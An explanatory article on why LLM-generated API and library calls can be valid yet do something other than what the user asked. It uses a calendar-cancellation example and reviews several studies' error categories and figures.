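# Misread User Intent in API Calls Generated by Large Language Models

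## What a correct API call requires

A large language model produces text, and much other software takes instructions as text, so developers can connect the two. An application programming interface (API) is the part of a program or service that other programs may use. An API call is a request that names one of the interface's operations and supplies the details it needs. The user types a request in ordinary language, the model turns it into an API call, and a conventional program carries out the call.

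The receiving program rejects malformed calls from a model, but it can accept a well-formed call that does something the user did not ask for. Researchers commonly attribute accepted but wrong calls to a misreading of the user's intent. In *AutoFeedback*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) judged misread intent to be the main source of errors in the calls they examined, but other researchers, using different error categories and newer models, rank it differently. Such errors can be harmful because API calls can change things as well as look them up. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes refunds for lost orders among the actions a developer might let a model perform.

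### Functions, arguments and schemas

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an API as a "system access point or library function" with a well-defined syntax. The definition covers both remote services, such as an online calendar, and libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs. Each operation that an API offers is a function, which papers on AI agents usually call a tool and programmers often call a method.

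Suppose a calendar service offers three functions. `list_events` takes a start and an end time and returns the events between them, each with an identifier, a title, the organizer and the other attendees. `cancel_event` cancels a meeting for everyone and notifies the attendees; only the organizer may use it. `decline_event` records that the user will not attend, and the meeting goes ahead for the others. The user types "cancel my Friday 3 pm meeting with Dana". The user organized that meeting, and its identifier is `evt_204`.

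A function's parameters are the named slots that a caller fills, and arguments are the values that go into them. `cancel_event` has a parameter `event_id`, and `evt_204` is the argument that belongs there. Developers describe each function to the model in a schema, a machine-readable statement of its name, its parameters, their types and which of them the caller must supply. It usually comes with a description in plain words:

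```json
{
  "name": "cancel_event",
  "description": "Cancel a meeting that the user organizes. Removes it for all attendees and notifies them.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": { "type": "string" },
      "message": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["event_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The part under `input_schema` follows JSON Schema, a common notation for rules about data. It requires a text value for `event_id`, allows a message, and in its last line rules out every other parameter. A program called a validator can check any set of arguments against rules like these. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, forbids validation rules from accepting or rejecting on the basis of anything besides the schema and the input, which here is the set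 of arguments. This keeps the check quick and repeatable, but it also means the check cannot take the user's request into account.

### How a model writes a call

OpenAI breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and the available functions. The model returns a call. The application runs the code behind the function and sends the result back to the model, which then answers the user or writes another call. Nothing in this loop compares the call with the request unless a developer adds a step for it.

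The model receives the function descriptions as text. OpenAI formats them in a syntax the model was trained on and inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions that accompany the user's words. Anthropic's *Define tools*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, describes a prompt that begins with a sentence about the available tools, followed by formatting instructions, the schemas, and the developer's own instructions.

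The model then generates a call the same way it generates any other output. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token; the software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. When developers stream a call from OpenAI's models, the function's name arrives first and the arguments follow in fragments. The model has therefore already chosen between `cancel_event` and `decline_event` when it fills in `event_id`, although many models can write out some reasoning before the call. Developers can restrict the choice of tokens so that the output must fit the schema (constrained decoding). Where an API has very many functions, a function retriever can rank them by how closely their descriptions match the request.

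The Friday request takes two calls, because the user gave a day, a time and a name, while `cancel_event` needs an identifier. The model first calls `list_events` for Friday, receives the list with `evt_204` in it, and then writes:

```json
{ "name": "cancel_event", "arguments": { "event_id": "evt_204" } }
```

A language model that makes calls over several steps and reads their results in this way is an agent.

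### Five tests

A correct call passes five tests, and the order matters, since each presupposes the ones before it.

1. The call parses: software can break the text down into a function name and arguments.
2. The function exists.
3. The arguments satisfy the function's schema.
4. The call executes: the service carries it out without an error.
5. The effect is the one that the user requested.

A call that passes the first three is valid, whether or not it does what the user asked. The table shows how attempts at the Friday request can fail. `evt_219` is another meeting with Dana, at 10 am the same day.

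| What the model writes | First test it fails | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "cancel_event", "arguments": {"event_id": "evt_204"` | 1: the closing braces are missing | Parse error |
| `{"name": "remove_meeting", "arguments": {"event_id": "evt_204"}}` | 2: the API has no such function | Unknown function |
| `{"name": "cancel_event", "arguments": {"message": "Sorry!"}}` | 3: `event_id` is missing | Invalid arguments |
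| `{"name": "cancel_event", "arguments": {"event_id": "friday-3pm-dana"}}` | 4: the calendar has no such event | Event not found |
| `{"name": "decline_event", "arguments": {"event_id": "evt_204"}}` | 5: the meeting still stands for Dana | Success |
| `{"name": "cancel_event", "arguments": {"event_id": "evt_219"}}` | 5: the wrong meeting is off | Success |

The call to `remove_meeting` is a hallucinated call, one that names a function or parameter that does not exist. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know how much aspirin is left. The model writes `find_aspirin_number()`, a plausible name for a function that does not exist, instead of `list_medicines(name='aspirin')`. A made-up parameter is harder to catch than a made-up function. The validator rejects one here only because the schema's last line forbids extra parameters, which JSON Schema allows by default.

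Failures of the first three tests are common enough to have standard codes. The JSON-RPC specification (JSON-RPC Working Group, 2010), which defines a widely used format for calls between programs, assigns separate codes to text that does not parse, a function that does not exist and invalid parameters. It also includes an example of two valid calls with different effects. Calling `subtract` with the arguments 42 and 23 returns 19, and calling it with 23 and 42 returns −19. Only a person who knows which number the user wanted to subtract can tell which call is right.

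The fourth test depends on the service's own rules and the data it holds at that moment, which may not appear in the schema. Microsoft's calendar service, a real counterpart of the invented one, lets only the organizer cancel a meeting and returns an error if an attendee tries. Its function for declining a meeting accepts a proposal for a new time, but even a well-formed proposal returns an error if the event does not allow them. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model calls a route planner with latitude and longitude in the wrong order. The types are right, but the call fails on execution and returns only the code 20000. If both numbers lie between −90 and 90, the reversed pair is also a point on the globe, so a planner could accept the call and return a route to the wrong place.

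Systems draw the line between the third and fourth tests in different places. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside programs, separates "protocol errors", such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, from "tool execution errors". It counts a date in the wrong format as an execution error, along with service failures and violations of the service's business rules. Neither category covers a call that does something other than what the user asked. The server could hardly detect such a call, since the message it receives contains a function name and arguments but not the conversation that led to them.

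So a machine can run the first four tests without knowing the user's purpose. The first three need only the call and the schemas. The fourth needs the service or a faithful copy of it. Running the fourth test on a live service carries out the action, so testing whether `cancel_event` executes would send Dana the notice.

The service's reply often doesn't help with the fifth test. Microsoft's functions for cancelling and declining both return "202 Accepted" with an empty body when they succeed. Services differ in whether they accept an organizer's mistaken `decline_event` call. According to Nylas' *Send RSVP*, documentation for an interface to several calendar services, Google lets organizers answer "no" to their own meetings, and other providers do not. The invented calendar behaves like Google's.

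To automate the fifth test, researchers need a stand-in for the user's purpose. They often use a reference call, which annotators have recorded as correct, and have a program compare the model's output with it. The result is only as good as the annotators' record of what the user wanted. If they recorded only `cancel_event`, a strict comparison marks `list_events` as a mistake, even though it is a sensible first step.

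### Intent errors and selection errors

An intent error is a valid call, or series of calls, that carries out a different task from the one the user requested. The last two calls in the table are intent errors. A selection error is a call to an existing function other than the one the request needs. Declining the Friday meeting is both. Cancelling `evt_219` is an intent error but not a selection error, because the function is right and the argument is wrong, so a count of wrong function names will miss it.

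An observer can detect a selection error by comparing two function names, but misread intent is only one possible explanation for the error. Suppose the description of `decline_event` were "removes a meeting from the calendar". A model might then pick it for the Friday request because it misunderstood what the function does, even though it understood what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues treat a call to the wrong documented function as a misunderstanding of the user, which is a reasonable first guess but does not follow from the name alone.

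The user's wording doesn't determine the right function either. If Dana had organized the meeting, `cancel_event` would fail because the user wouldn't have permission, and `decline_event` would probably be the closest available match to what the user wanted. The request would still say "cancel", but the right function depends on who organized the meeting, which is recorded in the calendar and which the user never mentioned.

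### Clear, underspecified and unsupported requests

A model can generate a wrong call from a clear request. The Friday request is clear as long as the calendar holds only one meeting with Dana at that hour. It contains no identifier, but the model can look one up with `list_events`, so the omission doesn't make the request unclear. If the model then cancels the 10 am meeting, the fault lies in how it handled the request.

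An underspecified request lacks information needed to choose the function or fill its arguments. For example, "Cancel my meeting with Dana" is underspecified if the user has two meetings with Dana on Friday. The model can find both meetings by listing the calendar events, but only the user knows which one to cancel. If the model guesses, the call will be valid and will execute whichever meeting it picks.

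The Model Context Protocol lets a server respond to a call by requesting more input, as in its example of a server that requests the user's GitHub name. This helps when the server lacks information it needs. Here the server has everything it needs to cancel either meeting, so the call would not trigger such a request.

Whether a request is clear or underspecified is a matter of judgement. If a user mentions the Friday meeting and it recurs every week, most people would assume the user means this Friday's, but the user could mean the whole series. Microsoft's service gives a single occurrence its own identifier, so a call can refer to either one meeting or the series. Two careful annotators might well disagree about whether a model should have asked which one the user meant.

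An unsupported request is one that no available function can fulfil. "Move my Friday 3 pm meeting with Dana to Monday" is unsupported because nothing in the invented API changes an event's time or creates a new event. The model should say so and leave the calendar unchanged. It might call `cancel_event` because that accomplishes half of the move, but this would cancel the meeting without rescheduling it. By default, OpenAI's models may answer without calling any function, but a developer can turn on a setting that requires at least one call, which makes a plain refusal impossible. Anthropic offers a similar setting on some models, but several of its recent ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, reject it.

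All of these requests can lead to the same output, a valid cancellation of a meeting that the user wanted to keep. An analyst can't tell which situation produced it from a log of the calls alone, and also needs the user's words, the list of functions and the state of the calendar.

### Calls to services and calls inside code

Research on these errors covers two settings. In one, a user gives an instruction and the model writes a call to a service, as in the calendar example and most of the work by Liu and colleagues. In the other, the model writes program code that calls library functions. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) studied the second setting in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*. They took real Python and Java files, removed either a function's name or its arguments, and had models fill the gap. A typical gap follows a line that defines a web address and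 should be filled with `get`, the function that fetches the page.

The five tests also apply to calls in program code, with some changes. A compiler or interpreter parses the call and looks up the function, the function's declared parameters replace the schema, and execution means running the program. The fifth test changes most, because there may be no user instruction and the purpose then has to be inferred from the surrounding code. In one example from Zhuo and colleagues, a function named `farthest` should find the point farthest from a reference point, which requires the length of each vector. The model used `np.abs`, a real function that returns the absolute value of each component separately. Zhuo and colleagues call this "intent misuse". It corresponds to an intent error because the function exists and the syntax is valid, but the call doesn't calculate what the program needs.

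The settings also differ in when a wrong call does harm. A calendar call takes effect as soon as the application sends it, whereas a library call has no effect until somebody runs the program. A programmer therefore has a chance to read the library call first, but may not notice the mistake if the call looks as plausible as `np.abs`.

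## The study that named misread intent as the main source of errors

The claim that misread intent is the main cause of wrong API calls comes from a short error analysis that Liu and colleagues published in October 2024. They were building a system to correct models' calls and first wanted to know which mistakes it would need to fix. They sorted errors by their location in the call, because a program can find that location and report it back to the model. The claim about intent is their interpretation of the errors at one of those locations.

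### The datasets and models

The analysis covers 3,775 requests from four datasets.

| Dataset | Functions | Requests | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 2,138 | 3,146 | Synthetic functions in 1,000 subject areas, such as healthcare and fitness |
| MP-API | 26 | 379 | Chinese instructions for a Python library of materials chemistry |
| ToolAlpaca-single | 40 | 116 | Tasks for real services, split up so that one call is enough |
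| ToolAlpaca-mix | 94 | 134 | Tasks that need 1.38 calls on average |

API-Bank makes up five sixths of the requests, so a pooled count would mostly describe API-Bank. In *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) released two datasets under that name: an evaluation set of 753 calls annotated by people, and a larger training set written by ChatGPT. The sizes Liu and colleagues give match the training set almost exactly (2,138 functions and 3,147 single calls). To produce it, Li and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to invent subject areas, then functions, then requests, and finally the reference calls. ChatGPT therefore invented most of the user requests in the 2024 study, as well as the functions they needed.

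Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-v0.2-7B and ToolAlpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-2-7B trained further on ToolAlpaca's data. For the Chinese dataset they added Chinese versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. All these models are now old, and all except GPT-3.5 Turbo have only seven or eight billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the paper, in the later experiments on correction but did not list it for the error analysis.

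### Four categories, tested in order

Liu and colleagues compared each generated call with the reference call and checked for four kinds of fault in order, E1 to E4, stopping at the first one they found. The right-hand column of the table relates their categories to the five tests for a correct call: it parses, names a function that exists, matches the schema, executes, and has the effect the user requested.

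| Category | What it covers | First test failed |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | No call, or one that does not parse | 1 |
| E2.1 | The name of another documented function | 3, 4 or 5 |
| E2.2 | The right name in the wrong style, such as `user_login` for `userLogin` | 2 |
| E2.3 | An invented name close in meaning to the right one | 2 |
| E3 | A parameter name that the function does not have | 3 |
| E4.1 | An argument of the wrong type | 3 |
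| E4, other | A call with none of these faults that fails on execution or does not meet the user's requirements | 4 or 5 |

E3 has three sub-types that mirror those of E2: a parameter borrowed from another function, a parameter in the wrong style, and an invented parameter with a similar meaning. A missing required argument has no category of its own.

Under the stopping rule, a call with both the wrong function and the wrong arguments counts once, under E2, and nobody examines its arguments. Some E2.1 calls may therefore break the schema of the function they name, which would make them invalid calls and not intent errors as defined here. Similarly, an unparseable call counts as E1 whichever function the model was trying to use, so the E1 count can include calls that also had selection errors.

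The claim about intent depends on the rule for E2.1. When a model names a function that exists in the documentation but is not the right one, Liu and colleagues consider this "a misunderstanding of user intent". They describe no separate check of how the model interpreted the request. Their correction system has no reference call to compare against, so it applies the same label whenever the model's choice differs from the function that a retriever ranks first. If the retriever ranks the wrong function first, the system labels a correct call as a misunderstanding of the user.

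### What the analysis found

Liu and colleagues chart the distribution of errors and rank the categories in the text without giving percentages. They name E2.1, misread intent, as the main source of errors. LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo often produced calls that would not parse, and LLaMA-2-7B also wrote function names in the wrong style or made them up. Wrong parameter names were relatively rare. The remaining errors in E4 "take up a large portion" of the total, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of classifying argument values.

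The study gives percentages elsewhere for GPT-3.5 Turbo on API-Bank, under five methods of improving its calls. One method, LMQL, supplies a template for the call, and the model fills in only the argument values. With LMQL, 2.23% of the calls had an E2 error and 29.37% had an E4 error. The other four methods give the model feedback on its first attempt. Under those methods, E4 errors were between five and sixteen times as common as E2 errors.

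These figures don't refute the chart, because none of them measures the model working unaided. Feedback may correct names more easily than values, and the LMQL template puts the function name outside the parts the model fills in, which may be enough to keep wrong names rare. But E4 errors were common for this model on by far the largest dataset, affecting at least 14.5% of its calls under every method.

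### From a wrong function to a misread request

Even if E2.1 was the most common error, misread intent may not have been the most common cause. In the calendar example, Liu and colleagues would attribute the call to `decline_event` to a misunderstanding of the user. The scheme in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) leads to the opposite conclusion. It has one category for invented function names and two for existing functions that were wrongly chosen. If the chosen function resembles the right one, as `send_sms` resembles `send_email`, the model is taken to have understood the request and confused two related functions. Only an unrelated choice, such as `create_user` for a request to delete an account, counts as a failure to understand the user's intent. Declining a meeting is closely related to cancelling it, so under this scheme the model that called `decline_event` would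 be taken to have understood the user.

Neither rule establishes what caused the error. A model can also choose `decline_event` because it misread the request, taking "cancel my meeting" to mean "tell Dana I'm not coming". The similarity between two functions measures only how far the call is from the right one, and a misreading can be slight or severe. To separate the causes, a researcher would have to vary one thing at a time, for example by rewriting the function's description while keeping the request the same. If the error disappears, the description was at least part of the problem.

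*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it generates a token, in failures on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark. In 80% of the failures, the model gave most attention to the description of the correct function, against 21% expected by chance, but called a different function. Moving or repeating that description in the prompt repaired at most 23% of the failures, while interventions on the step from attention to choice repaired 59–91%. Attention is only indirect evidence of understanding, but a model that had mistaken the request for a different task should attend mostly to the function for that task, and in these failures it usually didn't.

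Some calls counted as E2.1 errors may have been correct. API-Bank and MP-API, which together contain 93% of the requests, had no working servers, so Liu and colleagues accepted a call there only if it was identical to the reference call. They acknowledge that a call can differ from the reference and still meet the user's requirements. If two functions would both do the job and the reference names one, a model that picks the other is counted as having misunderstood the user.

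The references can also be wrong. Li and colleagues report that annotators checked 100 random samples from API-Bank's training set and found 94% usable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, unaided, failed on 37% of requests in that dataset. If the other 6% of samples all made correct calls look like errors, they would account for about a sixth of those failures. This is a rough upper limit because the sample was small.

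Other machine-written data may be worse. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used automated checks to find faults in ToolAlpaca's training data. The checks flagged 35.5% of the reference call sequences, although only about 70% of such flags were right in a hand-checked sample. People had validated ToolAlpaca's separate test set.

Benchmarks with more careful references have the same problem. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 verdicts from four current benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of them (18.5%), including 40 of the 200 from BFCL. In one case from another benchmark, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark failed it because the reference answer, $1,628, included the cancelled flights. In other disputed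 cases, the benchmark passed an agent that had not done what the user asked.

This suggests that the share of E2.1 errors overstates misread intent, but many intent errors may be counted under E4 instead. A call that cancels the wrong meeting with Dana is counted among the "other" E4 errors, along with every other call that names the right function and runs but doesn't meet the user's requirements. These "other" errors also include harmless differences, because exact matching penalises any variation in an argument's wording, and more than four fifths of the parameters that Liu and colleagues counted in API-Bank take text. The true share of intent errors could therefore be higher or lower than the share of E2.1 errors.

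### API-Bank's own error analysis

Li and colleagues had published their own error analysis of the smaller, human-annotated evaluation set a year earlier. They ran the calls on working software and counted a call as correct if it made the same database queries or changes as the reference and returned the same results. This is more lenient than exact matching. They broke down the errors of three models: Alpaca, a small open model; Lynx, the same model after further training on API-Bank's training set; and GPT-4. A dash means they list no figure.

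| Error | Alpaca | Lynx | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 36.77% | 5.29% | – |
| Call does not parse | 23.65% | 6.88% | 17.86% |
| Function name differs from the reference | 15.93% | 61.38% | – |
| Search for a function fails | – | – | 67.86% |
| Call raises an exception | – | 16.40% | – |
| Invalid arguments | 7.96% | 8.47% | 7.14% |
| Missing arguments | 1.17% | 1.59% | 7.14% |

Each model has a different leading error, and training alone changed Alpaca's from making no call to naming the wrong function. GPT-4's leading error depends on the set-up. For some tasks, the model was not given the list of functions and had to find one by sending keywords to a search function, which GPT-4 often did poorly. This error could not occur in an application that lists every function in the prompt. The GPT-4 percentages also appear to rest on few cases, since they exactly match 19, 5, 2 and 2 errors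 out of 28, although a multiple of 28 would also fit.

The third row is the closest to E2. Li and colleagues call it "API hallucination" and define it as any mismatch between the function name in the call and the name in the reference. This definition covers both invented and real functions, so calling `decline_event` instead of `cancel_event` would count as a hallucination. They also attribute some of Lynx's errors to the model calling functions from its training that the prompt did not mention. Liu and colleagues improve on this definition by separating real functions from invented ones, and they attribute the mistaken calls to real functions to misread intent. The two teams explain mismatched names differently, and neither tested its explanation.

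Li and colleagues also give an example of a misunderstanding that has little to do with the user. A function needed a stock code, but the model passed the company's name. It had evidently identified the right company but not what the parameter required.

### What "dominant" can mean

Liu and colleagues' results show only that E2.1 was the most frequent error label among mostly small models from 2024 or earlier, working on mostly machine-written requests. To conclude that misread intent was dominant, they would need to show that most E2.1 calls came from misreading the request and that the large remainder in E4 did not change the ranking. The ranking also depends on how finely the errors are divided. E2.1 is a narrow, clearly defined sub-type, while "other" E4 errors are whatever is left over, and dividing E4 differently could produce a larger or smaller competing category.

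Which kind of error is most common also depends on the model and the mix of tasks. In *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) tested five much newer models on 2,500 Chinese requests that needed at least one call. They recorded whether required functions were missing and whether arguments were wrong, without inferring why. GPT-5.4 missed a required function on 33.7% of the requests and got arguments wrong on 17.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed a function on 14.0% and got arguments wrong on 18.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro made slightly more argument errors than missed functions on the original mix of tasks. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy requests from 40% to 60%, its missed functions became more common than its argument errors, at 11.6% against 9.9%.

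## How studies of generated code classify intent errors

Researchers who study AI-written code also separate calls that do the wrong job from calls that don't work, but often no user has told the model what the job is. When Zhuo and colleagues had models fill gaps in existing files, annotators inferred the purpose of each call from the surrounding code. The annotators found many real functions used in the wrong place, but invented functions were more common in every comparison. Two studies from 2024 rank departures from the request first, using categories that cover much more than API calls.

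### Intent without a user

Zhuo and colleagues took their files from The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code from GitHub. They picked 3,000 distinct functions in Python and 3,000 in Java, found a call to each one in a programmer's code, and removed either the function's name or its arguments. Three code-completion models filled the gaps: StarCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose weights are public, and GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The team compared each of the 36,000 completions with the programmer's original, and people inspected completions that did not match. The team could not run the completions because the files came without their dependencies or tests.

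The annotators labelled a mismatch as intent misuse if the function existed and the syntax was valid but the function did not suit the purpose of the code. In the `np.abs` example, the programmer had used `vx.magnitude` to get the vector's length. The definition attributes such errors to "the model's misunderstanding of the method's purpose", so "intent" refers to the purpose of the code, while the supposed misunderstanding is about the function. AutoFeedback describes the same symptom in its category E2.1, where the model calls a real function but not the right one, and attributes it to the model misunderstanding the user.

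The annotators did not count the model's function as misuse if it would have done the job equally well. For example, two logging or two plotting functions may be interchangeable. This is an advantage over the exact matching in the AutoFeedback analysis.

Sometimes the code shown to the model doesn't make clear what the call is meant to do. For a missing function name, the model saw the code before the gap and the arguments after it, but not the rest of the file. If only `requests` came before the gap and a web address after it, both `get`, which fetches the page, and `head`, which fetches only its headers, would fit. A later line that reads the page's content would show that `get` was intended, but the model would not see it. Such gaps resemble underspecified requests, and they may be one reason why all three models failed on the same 278 Python function names, nearly two thirds of those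 that Qwen2.5-Coder, the most accurate model, got wrong. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the overlap to the models' shared weakness in reasoning about APIs.

The annotators could see which function the programmer had chosen, but they had to judge why. Zhuo and colleagues adapted their categories from research on human programmers' mistakes, which includes a "replacement" category for using the wrong function in place of the right one. They dropped that category because isolated snippets don't reveal enough about the intended functionality, although identifying intent misuse requires much the same judgement.

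Two members of the team, both with more than five years' experience in Python and Java, labelled the cases. Each began with 50 random samples and looked up functions online where necessary. They then compared notes, revised the definitions over several rounds and labelled the remaining cases independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

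That agreement is very high, but annotators who write the rules together can learn to agree. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sorted 557 wrong solutions to short Python exercises. Agreement about the causes of errors was only 0.37 on a similar scale in the first round, but reached 0.91 after several revisions of the categories. A high kappa is good evidence that two people applied a definition the same way, but they could agree perfectly that a function is wrong without knowing why the model chose it.

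### How common intent misuse was

It is unclear how many completions Zhuo and colleagues labelled. The abstract gives 3,209 misuses of function names and 3,492 of arguments, while the method section describes a sample of 1,200 mismatches. The larger figures seem more likely because the team tested its repair tool, Dr.Fix, on 10% of the misuses by StarCoder and Copilot. That sample contained 524 misuses, which implies about 5,240 from those two models alone.

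The table shows percentages of the mismatches that the annotators inspected. "Acceptable" means the completion differed from the original but was not a misuse. The remaining mismatches were missing or redundant items.

| Model and language | Names: intent misuse | Names: hallucination | Names: acceptable | Arguments: intent misuse | Arguments: hallucination | Arguments: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
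| StarCoder, Python | 30.4 | 40.9 | 20.4 | 7.4 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| StarCoder, Java | 27.0 | 34.6 | 16.9 | 5.5 | 43.3 | 28.0 |
| Copilot, Python | 25.0 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 |
| Copilot, Java | 22.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Python | 23.6 | 29.4 | 32.5 | 6.5 | 23.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Java | 20.5 | 26.8 | 30.5 | 4.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 |

Intent misuse made up 20.5% to 30.4% of the mismatched function names, and hallucination was more common in all six rows, by 5.8 to 10.5 percentage points. If the samples contained only 300 cases per row, the smallest of these gaps could easily be due to chance, but it is unlikely that hallucination would be more common in all six rows by chance.

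Acceptable completions are not errors, so a ranking of errors should leave them out. Without them, intent misuse rises to 38% of StarCoder's misused function names in Python (30.4 out of 79.6), and hallucination rises to 51%. The figures are 34% and 45% for Copilot, and 35% and 44% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The order stays the same, but intent misuse accounts for over a third of the errors for all three.

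Zhuo and colleagues suggest that newer models capture the intended function more reliably, because the share of intent misuse falls from StarCoder to Qwen2.5-Coder. Much of that fall comes from the growing number of acceptable mismatches, so the number of errors per gap is a better measure. StarCoder mismatched 24.4% of the Python function names, Copilot 36.3% and Qwen2.5-Coder 14.6%. If the inspected cases were typical, StarCoder committed intent misuse in 7.4% of all Python name gaps, Copilot in 9.1% and Qwen2.5-Coder in 3.4%. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Coder did better than StarCoder, but Copilot did worse, even though its share of intent misuse in the table is smaller than StarCoder's.

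For arguments, intent misuse made up only 4.0% to 7.4% of mismatches. The function was already in place, so the models could not choose the wrong one. The definition of intent misuse is also mostly about choosing functions, and it is hard to classify a real but wrong value, such as the identifier of the 10 am meeting in the calendar example. Hallucination was not always the most common type of argument mismatch either. In Python, Copilot and Qwen2.5-Coder left out required arguments slightly more often than they invented something.

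The boundary between intent errors and hallucinations is also blurred. Zhuo and colleagues define hallucination as introducing a function or parameter that does not exist "or is not required for the task". Read literally, the second condition also covers real functions that do the wrong job. One of their examples of a hallucinated parameter is the name of a list of menu titles that does not exist in the program. In the terms used for service calls, this is an invented argument value for a real parameter.

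An invented function may also have the wrong purpose. In one Java file, the programmer had called `checkIntervalContains`, which checks whether a number lies within a range, but the model wrote `setCubic`. No such function exists, so the annotators labelled it a hallucination. But the name suggests a function that sets up a cubic polynomial, which would have been wrong even if it existed. Because each error gets only one label, a count of intent misuse leaves out cases where the model both misjudged the purpose and invented the function.

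### Why broader categories rank first

In the two studies from 2024, models wrote whole function bodies from written descriptions, so the code could be compared with an explicit request. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,120 such programs and found 1,212 "hallucinations", defined as plain conflicts between the code and something the model was told or ought to know. Of these, 39.60% were conflicts with the requirements, 34.90% were conflicts with knowledge, such as how a library works, and 25.50% were inconsistencies within the code. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar scheme to 230 tasks from real Python projects. It classified 43.53% of hallucinations as "task requirement conflicts", 31.91% as conflicts with factual knowledge and 24.56% as conflicts with the surrounding project.

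Many requirement conflicts don't involve the choice of an API function. In one case from *Beyond Functional Correctness*, the description defines `register_value` as a dictionary key, but the model treats it as a value. Returning "OK" when the description specifies "SUCCESS" is also a requirement conflict. Zhang and colleagues include missing functionality in this category, such as when a model ignores an instruction about time zones.

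These errors also include violations of requirements that nobody wrote down. About 7 of the 43.53 percentage points are "non-functional" violations, which concern security, performance and coding style. In the security example, the model reads a file with `yaml.load`, while the original program uses the safer `yaml.safe_load`. Both functions exist, so this is a selection error, but the description did not mention security, so a model could follow it exactly and still make this mistake.

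Zhang and colleagues put most selection errors in another category, "API knowledge conflicts", which covers functions that are similar to the right one but wrong for the task, along with bad arguments, missing checks and poor exception handling. Calling `np.abs` to get the length of a vector would belong there. These conflicts account for 20.41% of the total, and the paper does not break that figure down. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat as a failure of knowledge what Zhuo and colleagues treat as a failure of intent. Classifying these errors differently could change the size of the leading category and its lead over the others.

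The two broad categories don't match each other either. Liu, Liu and colleagues don't count incomplete programs or mistakes in reasoning as hallucinations. For example, one exercise defines a sequence of numbers whose second term is 3. A program that sets this term to 1 counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the description. Another program gets the term right but fails because it tries to read a later term before calculating it, and this does not count. Of the 1,962 programs that failed their tests, 899 contained no hallucination in this sense. Requirement conflicts are the most common type of hallucination, but there are only about 480 of them, so they can have affected at most a quarter of the failing programs.

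Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by recording an error's location separately from its cause. They found that a wrong argument could result from a wrong constant, faulty arithmetic or a wrong function or variable. Across their six models, the most common causes were an incorrect condition and a completely wrong approach to the task. None of GPT-4's 18 wrong solutions had its error in a function call. This is partly because the exercises needed few library functions, but it also means that a model can misread a task without calling the wrong function.

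These rankings come mostly from weak models. The best in the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, solved 10.4% of the tasks, and StarCoder2 solved 0.04%. A later revision of *Beyond Functional Correctness* adds DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers. In its output, behaviour that conflicts with the description falls from the most common type of hallucination to the third most common. Conflicts with library or project knowledge make up a larger share of its hallucinations than of any other model's. Liu, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that better reasoning helps a model follow requirements, though it doesn't supply facts about a project that the prompt leaves out.

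### Errors that developers notice

Developers also encounter these errors in their own work. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of 87 problem types from three sources: 230 GitHub changes in which developers fixed AI-written code, 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT or its user pointed out a mistake, and 185 passages from interviews with 20 people who program with AI tools.

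The team found 36 cases of a wrong API and 32 of wrong parameters. One developer trusted Copilot's call to `selectRelevantChunks()` and later discovered that it should have been `selectChunks()`. In a conversation about a keyboard program, ChatGPT tried to detect the Caps Lock key by passing the code 20 to a real function, but the library uses that code for the letter T. This is an intent error in which ChatGPT identified the right key and function but passed the wrong argument.

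Functions and attributes that don't exist accounted for 68 cases, about twice as many as wrong APIs. Tufano and colleagues list them separately, among errors that stop a program from being built. The order agrees with the results from Zhuo and colleagues, but the way these cases were collected favours errors that are easy to notice. A case entered the data only if a developer blamed an AI tool for it in writing, a ChatGPT reply included an apology for it, or an interviewee remembered it. An invented function usually causes an error message the first time somebody compiles or runs the code. A real function with the wrong effect may go unnoticed, and 19 of the 20 interviewees mentioned subtle bugs in code that looked valid. The true proportion of wrong APIs is therefore probably higher. The commits run only to October 2025, so the counts also reflect older tools.

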